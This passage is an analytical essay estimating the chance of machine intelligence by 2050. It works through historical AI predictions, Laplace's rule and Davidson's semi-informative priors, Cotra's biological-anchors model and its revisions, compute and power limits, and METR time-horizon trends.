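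Some early doubters had better reasons than a general distrust of hype. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the programming methods of the day, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his critique as one of its five cases. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer, one whose individual components have no simple function of their own, which is a fair description of a neural network. Both men had good reasons to doubt the methods they saw, but those reasons didn't show when someone would find better ones.

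### Patterns in 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala looked for biases in 95 forecasts made since 1950. They reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey.

One suspected bias is the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that forecasters place the arrival of AI at the end of their own lives, just in time for the technology to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die for 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of that point. About 17% would do so if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over sixty years, so there is little sign of the bias. This test does not address a common, looser version of the law, which says that forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes. That would be a weak accusation anyway, because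 a thirty-year-old whose honest median year is 2050 should expect to live to see it.

The forecasts give some support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, and the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be proved wrong.

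The year 2050 is now inside that suspicious range, but expert forecasts have not receded the way Good's did. Experts were already naming the 2040s in 2012, when 2050 was 38 years away, and the AI Impacts date for HLMI has since moved earlier.

The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts in a list based on it and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Counting a survey as one forecast also gives dozens of scientists the same combined weight as a single enthusiast.

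A better reason to distrust the experts is that they almost never find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom guess when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that has been open since the nineteenth century. If machine intelligence depends on ideas nobody has had yet, its date is very uncertain, which is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions that it will or won't arrive by 2050.

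Counting failed forecasts can also mislead, because until an event happens, every forecast of it that has come due is wrong. This was true of powered aeroplanes in 1902, a year before the first flight. To get a probability from the record, we need a rule for how quickly repeated failure should lower our expectations.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first day, every chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. The answer is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we treat each year of AI research as a failed attempt, the same reasoning gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n failures.

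This can be generalised to allow for more scepticism at the start. Let the chance of success next year be 1/(b + n + 1), where b works like a number of imaginary failures added before the real count begins. Laplace's own rule has b = 1. The chance that all of the next k years fail is then

(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + k − 1)/(b + n + k).

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (b + n)/(b + n + k). The chance of at least one success within k years is therefore k/(b + n + k).

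AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year from 1957 to 2026 as a failure, even though 2026 has a few weeks left, gives n = 70. The years from 2027 to 2050 give k = 24. With b = 1, the chance of machine intelligence by 2050 is 24/95, or about 25%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) argues that Laplace's rule gives probabilities that are too high. The rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given AI a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. These figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each try lasts. If a try lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once, so a sensible rule has to start with a lower probability.

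The next table shows how the starting chance affects the result. The third column gives the result for a 24-year period if the field had only just begun, and the last column takes the 70 failures into account.

| Chance of success in the first year | b | 24-year chance with no failures yet | 24-year chance after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 96% | 25% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 33% | 17% |
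| 1/100 | 99 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Seventy years of failure should sharply lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change that of someone who expected the job to take centuries. A sceptic who arrives at 6% therefore gets almost all of that doubt from the starting chance of 1/300, not from the field's history. Davidson makes the same point about his own forecasts for 2036, where any figure below about 5% has to come mainly from the starting chance.

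The formula also cannot give a chance above 24/94, or about a quarter, for 24 more tries after 70 failures, however small b is. This limit would be higher if each failure counted for less, but Davidson prefers settings in which failures count for at least as much as they do here. Anyone who puts the chance at one half must therefore be relying on something besides the number of years.

### How Davidson chooses the starting chance

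Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is somewhat stricter than machine intelligence, so his results tend to understate the chance of machine intelligence by 2050. He uses four classes of comparable events to estimate a starting chance.

He most trusts the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Because all eleven succeeded, he adjusts for the failures missing from the list and gives such a project a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year. A more optimistic reading gives it an even chance within 50 years, or about 1/50 in the first year.

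Two other reference classes set upper limits on the starting chance of AGI. If technologies that transform work and society have appeared only twice in history, AGI in particular should get less than 1/130 a year. The starting chance is also too high if the same method, applied to every grand project now under way, would predict many transforming inventions each decade. He puts that limit at roughly 1/100. The last class, well-known mathematical conjectures, has the best data but is the least relevant. Each conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

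Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, "perhaps higher". He calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a hundred thousand people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tries replacing years with 1% increases in the total research time ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because each extra researcher tends to add less than the one before. He assumes that every 1% increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

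To carry over the starting chance of 1/300, he takes the growth of a typical field from research effort in the United States, which rose by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI has grown by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers. One year of 11% growth contains as many 1% steps as 2.48 years of 4.3% growth (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 = 2.48). In his forecast from the end of 2020 to 2036, the 64 failed years therefore become about 159 and the 16 remaining years about 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4.2% when he counts calendar years.

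The same steps apply to 2050. The 70 failed years become 174, the 24 remaining years become 60, and the chance becomes 60/(299 + 174 + 60), or about 11% instead of 6%. Multiplying effort by 2.48 less than doubles the chance because faster growth adds past failures as well as future tries. With very little initial scepticism, the two effects cancel and the maximum chance stays at about a quarter.

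Growth in computing power raises the estimate further if compute matters enough. Davidson measures this growth in 1% increases in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a system. To compare compute with research, he uses an image-recognition test on which better methods cut the compute needed 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings, while total research time roughly doubled. If one doubling of research is worth five of compute, the chance of machine intelligence by 2036 is 7% if the most expensive training run costs \$100 million by then and 13% if it costs \$100 billion. If one doubling of research is worth only one of compute, those chances rise to 13% and 22%.

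His final estimate combines the three ways of counting and assigns an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible. It gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his figure for 2050 must lie between the two. Even his high estimate for 2100 is 35%. Someone who accepted this method and had no other evidence would have to reject a roughly even chance by 2050.

### Where the method breaks

The starting chance matters most, and it depends on what we think AGI resembles. A reader commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* notes that the same prior ought to fit mind reading or the defeat of ageing, since they belong to the same classes. Davidson could reply that fewer people are working on those, or that work on them started at a different time, but each adjustment is another judgement. Another reader, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*,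 a visual guide to the method, argues that the idea of a "first trial" of AGI is too unclear to have a probability. That seems too strong, because we can ask how likely success was within the first fifty years without identifying a first trial. Still, the objection is a good reason not to treat 1/300 as a measurement.

The start date is just as debatable. Davidson also considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. If earlier researchers never had adequate machines, we can learn little from their failures about the prospects of people who do. Counting from 2000 leaves 26 failures instead of 70. With b = 299, the chance by 2050 rises only from 6.1% to 6.9%, but with b = 1 it rises from 25% to 47%. People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, so the count could also start much earlier. That would make less difference than one might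 expect, because technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that Davidson counts the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 as only 139 to 220 modern years.

A sceptic can make the argument much stronger by assuming that several independent pieces are still missing. If two are missing, and researchers have failed to find either in 70 years, then even Laplace's generous rule gives each a 25% chance of being found by 2050, and both together about 6%. With three missing, the chance is under 2%. But independence is a drastic assumption. Davidson points out that, under it, solving 997 of 1,000 such problems would provide no evidence about the last three.

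Oddly, the method ignores visible progress. The formula counts 1974, when the field was short of money and its programs worked only on toy problems, as one failure, and would count 2026, when a system solved nearly all of FrontierMath, the same way. When he published in 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. If we assume that AGI does not arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Five years after publication, ignoring progress more plausibly makes the figures too low.

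One can defend the omission as a guard against hype, since impressive demonstrations don't affect a formula that counts only success or failure. Visible progress misled the field's founders. Some believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but chess programs went on to beat every human and could do nothing else. Forecasters who study the latest results can still expect too much progress, as they did in 2025 on a set of programming problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

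An estimate based only on the field's record of failure would be the same even if a machine were one step short of the goal. That is acceptable in a starting point, which is how Davidson presents his figures, but not in a final answer. Moving from 11% to 50% requires further evidence that is about eight times as likely if machine intelligence will arrive by 2050 as if it won't. The required factor is three when starting from 25% and about fifteen when starting from 6%. Success at chess never justified a factor of eight. A single model that can write, program and do advanced mathematics more plausibly does, because the early programs lacked that breadth.

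## Estimates from the computing power of the brain and of evolution

Forecasters can measure and project computing power, so they can use it to account for progress that a count of failed years leaves out. The simplest argument is that the brain does intellectual work with a finite amount of computation, so machine intelligence should become possible when people can afford about that much.

### From the retina to the whole brain

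The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the classic forecasts of this kind by projecting when growing computing power would match that of a brain. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the job of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, energy use or something else, so by this estimate matching it would take 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

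Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that Moravec counted only edge and motion detection, whereas the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts, gives more weight to a count of the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more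 than 10²¹ are needed.

In 2020, ten graphics chips costing about \$10,000 each could together perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at their peak. If hardware were all that mattered, a laboratory could have had machine intelligence for about \$100,000. But it also needed the right software, as Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised. Current methods produce that software through training, which means running the system an enormous number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games of Go. The computation needed for training therefore matters much more than the computation needed to run the finished system.

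### Six guesses at the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of that cost. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is not the same as machine intelligence, since machines that only made human workers far more productive could meet the definition. But Cotra based the computing requirement on the human brain, and Epoch AI's guide to the model, *Grokking bioanchors*, suggests that she would have used much the same figures for a somewhat different definition.

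Her six "anchors" are different ways to estimate how much computation it took to produce a human mind. For each anchor, the table gives her approximate median, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the probability she assigned to that anchor.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn roughly as efficiently as a growing child, with a penalty | 10²⁷ | 5% |
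| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes is enough | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
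| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of training data points. It grows a little more slowly than P because α is about 0.8. H, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

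If the model needs about one piece of data per parameter and each piece lasts 30 subjective seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, which matches the short-horizon median. If each piece lasts a year instead, the requirement rises about a millionfold.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and it matters greatly for originality. A trainer can grade a customer-service call in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. If machines can learn to choose good questions only from the results of whole projects, the long-horizon figure applies. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training computation, which would put the requirement nearer the short-horizon figure.

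She doubted the genome anchor because nobody had built a model that learned new games as flexibly as an animal. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if genome size set the cost of training, such a model would have cost only about \$2.25 million.

She also reduced the probability of amounts of computing power that companies could already afford, because if those were enough, someone would probably have succeeded already. That removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The final weights are her own judgements, and she acknowledged that other people's might differ.

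### When the compute becomes affordable

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by projecting three trends from 2025. She assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. In her projection, spending on the largest training run starts at \$1 billion and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

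Her figures allow a rough calculation for 2050. One billion dollars in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2050 the price has halved ten times, so a dollar buys about a thousand times as much. Spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s and is about \$500 billion by 2050, enough for a training run of 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms also become a thousand times more efficient, that run would equal one of 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a measure called effective compute.

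That is a little above the medium-horizon median and far below the long-horizon one, which is why the model gives a probability near one half. The probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Strictly, these are the chances that somebody could afford the training run. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances for the next few years, because regulation or some other bottleneck could intervene, and to understate them for the distant future, because researchers might have found another way to build machine intelligence by then.

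These estimates depend as much on economic assumptions as on biological ones. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's training requirements but replaced her trends with those forecast by superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years and the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. This lowered the estimated chance of machine intelligence by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, with a range of 7% to 32%.

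But the superforecasters' inputs soon proved too low. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was \$35 million, and Hadshar found that developers had passed that in 2023. At 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, \$35 million buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put the training compute of the largest models of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times as much. On the superforecasters' trends, nobody would have reached that until about 2036.

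### How the model has aged

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecast for transformative AI to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median year of 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she had expected. In March 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative. That is evidence about the pace of progress in one skill, and it doesn't amount to a new median forecast.

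Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's model to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind Cotra's model and a later one by Davidson with figures from the research group Epoch AI. In the models, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. Cotra and Davidson had expected efficiency to grow by only about 30% a year. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI was 2030.

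The rough calculation above supports this diagnosis. Cotra's assumptions implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is very close to the outside estimates for that year's models. She was therefore nearly right about the hardware.

She had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Her main evidence was the 44-fold gain in image recognition that Davidson also used. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later work found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, which have more room for improvement.

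Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly amounted to an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and that its forecast for algorithms was based on very little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reworked the model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. He thought Cotra's version was overconfident, partly because it used single values for uncertain rates.

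A reader in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a comment thread on the retrospective, observes that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Saying that she got one number wrong therefore oversimplifies. A model with this many adjustable parts can produce a date in the 2030s in several ways, so its agreement with current opinion is only modest evidence that either is right.

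### Passing the lifetime anchor

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. Training the largest models of 2025 took several hundred times as many. These models do not amount to machine intelligence, so current methods need more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime.

Cotra had expected this, and she multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand to account for how slowly neural networks learn. The language model GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play. But developers have probably passed the larger figure too. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, then 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ at 2020 efficiency, a hundred times her median for this anchor.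 The anchor can still be right only if the brain does far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or if slow learning multiplies the computation needed by much more than a thousand.

Even so, people become competent adults on a lifetime's computation, so at least one learning process needs no more than that. Evolution gives this process a head start by shaping the newborn brain, but it does so through a genome that holds only about 750 megabytes. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a shortage of hardware no longer explains why machine intelligence doesn't exist. An optimist can conclude that a better learning method might work on computers that laboratories already own. A sceptic can reply that the missing piece is then an idea, and that nobody can predict from chip prices when someone will have it.

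### Reaching the evolution anchor

To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra started with the first animals that had neurons, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that, like a tiny worm's, performed 10⁴ operations a second. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

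The largest models of 2025 fall short of this by a factor of about 10¹⁴. To close the gap by 2050, effective compute would have to grow nearly fourfold every year. If we count the improvement in algorithms since 2020, the required rate falls to about threefold. Both rates are well below the recent 10.7-fold a year, but either would have to continue for 25 years.

On Cotra's assumptions, higher spending contributes a factor of about 500 to this growth by 2050, and cheaper computation a factor of about 1,000. To supply the rest, algorithms would have to become about 1.8 times more efficient every year for 25 years. They have recently improved faster than that, but only over a short period.

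Researchers often treat the computation performed by evolution as an upper limit on what machine intelligence would require, because a search as long as evolution's should also produce intelligence. This limit may be too low. Cotra's total covers animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment, which a designer would have to simulate or replace. Intelligence may also have evolved here by luck. We would find ourselves on a planet where it evolved even if it had failed to evolve on a billion others, so its evolution here doesn't show that a second search of the same length would probably succeed.

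However, the evolutionary estimate may be too high. Natural selection was under no pressure to save computation, and engineers can choose smaller populations and clearer tests. Existing systems are also far more capable than the estimate implies. AlphaStar's entire training run took less computation than one second of evolution, so by that comparison it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

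One contributor to Edge, a website that publishes short essays by scientists, suspects that machine intelligence will need almost as much computation as evolution used. He gives it about a 10% chance of arriving within thirty years. Someone who is sure it will need that much computation and expects algorithms to improve slowly should put the chance of its arrival by 2050 well below one half.

### Whether biology sets the requirement

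Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects all such estimates. As Astral Codex Ten's *Bio Anchors* paraphrases his objection, people keep making forecasts from biology and the forecasts never work. The amount of computation that a brain or a species used does not determine how much an artificial design needs. A good design might need far less, though a bad one might fail with any amount. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but measuring the muscle power of birds would not have shown when this would change.

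One reply is that Cotra's method would have pointed to about 2050 even if applied years earlier, so its date has not kept receding as the early AI pioneers' dates did. This shows that the method is stable, but it could still be consistently wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offers a better defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which uses the anchors to limit the range of reasonable dates. If training by brute force will probably be affordable by some year, then machine intelligence will probably be possible by that year, and a cleverer method would only make it possible sooner.

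Yudkowsky expected earlier dates than Cotra. He reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover something better first. Astral Codex Ten judges that he was right to expect an earlier date, although the new methods he anticipated have not appeared and progress has come mostly from scaling up the old ones.

His objection is a strong argument against treating 46% as a measurement. It gives much less support to a low probability, because the unknown computing requirement could as easily be smaller than the anchors as larger. To defend a low probability, a sceptic needs a reason to think that current methods will fail at any affordable scale and that nobody will replace them in time.

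### How long the growth can last

The recent growth in computation, 3.6-fold a year, can't continue until 2050. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, higher spending and longer training runs must supply the remaining 2.7-fold increase each year. If spending alone supplied it, a training run that cost \$1 billion in 2025 would cost about \$150 billion in 2030 and pass 1% of American output around 2031. If the 2025 run cost half as much, spending would reach that level less than a year later. Longer runs could sustain the growth only briefly, since a company that trains one model for several years will finish with an outdated design.

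An estimate based on chips and electricity gives a similar date. Nvidia's H100 chip, which developers have used widely since 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and draws 700 watts. A 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 116,000 of these chips running at half their peak speed. If cooling and other equipment double the power, the run draws about 160 megawatts.

Suppose that computation grows 3.6-fold a year while chips double in speed every two years without using more power. By 2030, a 100-day run would need about 12 million chips and 17 gigawatts, around 3.5% of US electricity use, which might be feasible with enormous effort. By 2035, it would need about 1,800 gigawatts, nearly four times the country's present consumption. Growth at the recent rate therefore has to end in the early 2030s unless chips improve much faster. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates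 from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly forecasts that the growth of compute will start slowing around 2029.

Other components may become a constraint sooner. A reader commenting on *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* notes that computer memory per dollar has grown by only about 18% a year since 2010, while Cotra's price trend requires 32%. Memory had not been the limiting cost, but it could become so if this gap in growth rates lasts for enough years.

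Algorithms have no such physical limit in sight, so their progress is harder to predict. The same reader warns that it could slow as it did for compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Compilers improved quickly at first, but the efficiency of their output now takes 20 to 50 years to double. Progress on algorithms also depends partly on computation, because researchers test new ideas by training models. When budgets stop growing, efficiency gains may slow too, though AI systems that do some of the research could offset this.

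The table shows how a slowdown in the growth of effective compute would change the probabilities. Each row starts with about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in 2025 and uses Cotra's original weights. In the slow phase, effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year, assuming that prices and algorithms improve at the rates she assumed and spending grows only as fast as the economy. The probabilities are approximate readings of her anchors, not output from her spreadsheet.

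| Growth in effective compute | Level in 2050 (FLOP) | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold a year to 2030, then 1.8-fold | 2 × 10³⁹ | About 75% |
| 1.8-fold a year from 2025 | 3 × 10³⁵ | About 46% |
| 10.7-fold a year to 2030, then none | 2 × 10³⁴ | A little over 40% |

Each figure should be lowered by two to four percentage points, because developers have already exceeded the lowest estimated compute requirements without producing machine intelligence. After this correction, a slowdown in 2030 leaves the chance well above one half if moderate growth continues afterwards, and somewhat below one half if growth stops completely. Growth before 2030 matters so much because five more years at the recent rate would raise effective compute to a level not expected until the mid-2040s under Cotra's original assumptions.

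The top row probably overstates the optimistic case. It assumes that algorithms become three times more efficient every year for a decade, a gain of almost 60,000-fold, which may exceed the limits Cotra placed on such progress. Researchers also measure these gains on tasks that models can already do. A method that needs a third of the computation to reach a given score in predicting text may not save as much computation when a model is learning to choose research questions.

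The weight on "none of these" matters even more. Cotra gave it 10%, thought 25% would be defensible and could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. In the top row, which has the most favourable growth, about five sixths of the probability she gave to the six anchors is within reach by 2050. Someone who accepts that row but raises "none of these" to 40% gets a chance of five sixths of 60%, or one half. Any higher weight brings the chance below one half even in that row, unless researchers find a method that needs far less computation.

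## Extrapolating measured progress and AI's part in its own research

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much machine intelligence needs. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do and extrapolating the trend. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

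### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine-learning research. The easiest, such as picking out the one script in a list of files, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the average time of those who succeeded.

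Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is how long the task takes people, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It may need only ten minutes for each, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's working time.

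Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over those years, the best model's horizon doubled about every 207 days.

### Doubling times and the measurement ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of them, along with a later result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes from a news report.

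| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

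The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year. METR got 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of between three and four a year at the slowest of these rates, and by a factor of about seventeen at the fastest. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave 109 days from 2024 onwards, for mostly the same models.

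The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth in time horizons will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computation. A company can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times in a year, but once that budget is a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The slowdown isn't visible so far. Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had roughly reached that by the spring.

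METR can no longer measure the best models well. Only five of its 228 tasks take people as long as 16 hours, and METR called that horizon the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, METR has to use a handful of very long tasks to estimate the length at which the model would fail half the time. People have timed only five of the 31 tasks that are at least eight hours long, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as "nearly saturated" and mentions a modelling error that METR has since corrected, so the January figures are slightly out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

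A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has a less obvious ceiling. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number to compare models that took different tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The single number hides some unevenness, since Astra has a record 170 points on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

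About five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 4.5 points each time its effective compute doubles. So a doubling of effective compute has coincided with slightly less than a doubling of the time horizon.

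The index also supports the faster estimates of recent progress. Claude Opus 4.8, which researchers were using by the summer of 2026, is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. That gap equals a little over three doublings of the horizon in less than a year and a half, or about one every five months. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures rely on tasks that can be scored.

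### From 16 hours to 2050

Extending the seven-month trend to 2050 gives 41 more doublings and an absurd horizon of more than 17 billion working years. The horizon stops meaning much once it exceeds the length of the longest projects people do, so the useful question is when it will pass that point.

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as their target, partly because a new employee takes about a month to learn enough about a job to be useful, and a system with that horizon might be able to do the same. They projected that models would reach that target in about mid-2029 on the long-run trend, and perhaps as early as 2027 on the faster one. A month is too short for much of science, where a single project can take years.

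The next table shows the horizon at the end of 2050 if growth is much slower, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. The starting horizon is 16 hours at 50% success, about 3 hours at 80% success, or 9 minutes, Naam's figure for 80% success on real work at Google.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 years | From 16 hours | From 3 hours | From 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | 134,000 years | 25,000 years | 1,300 years |
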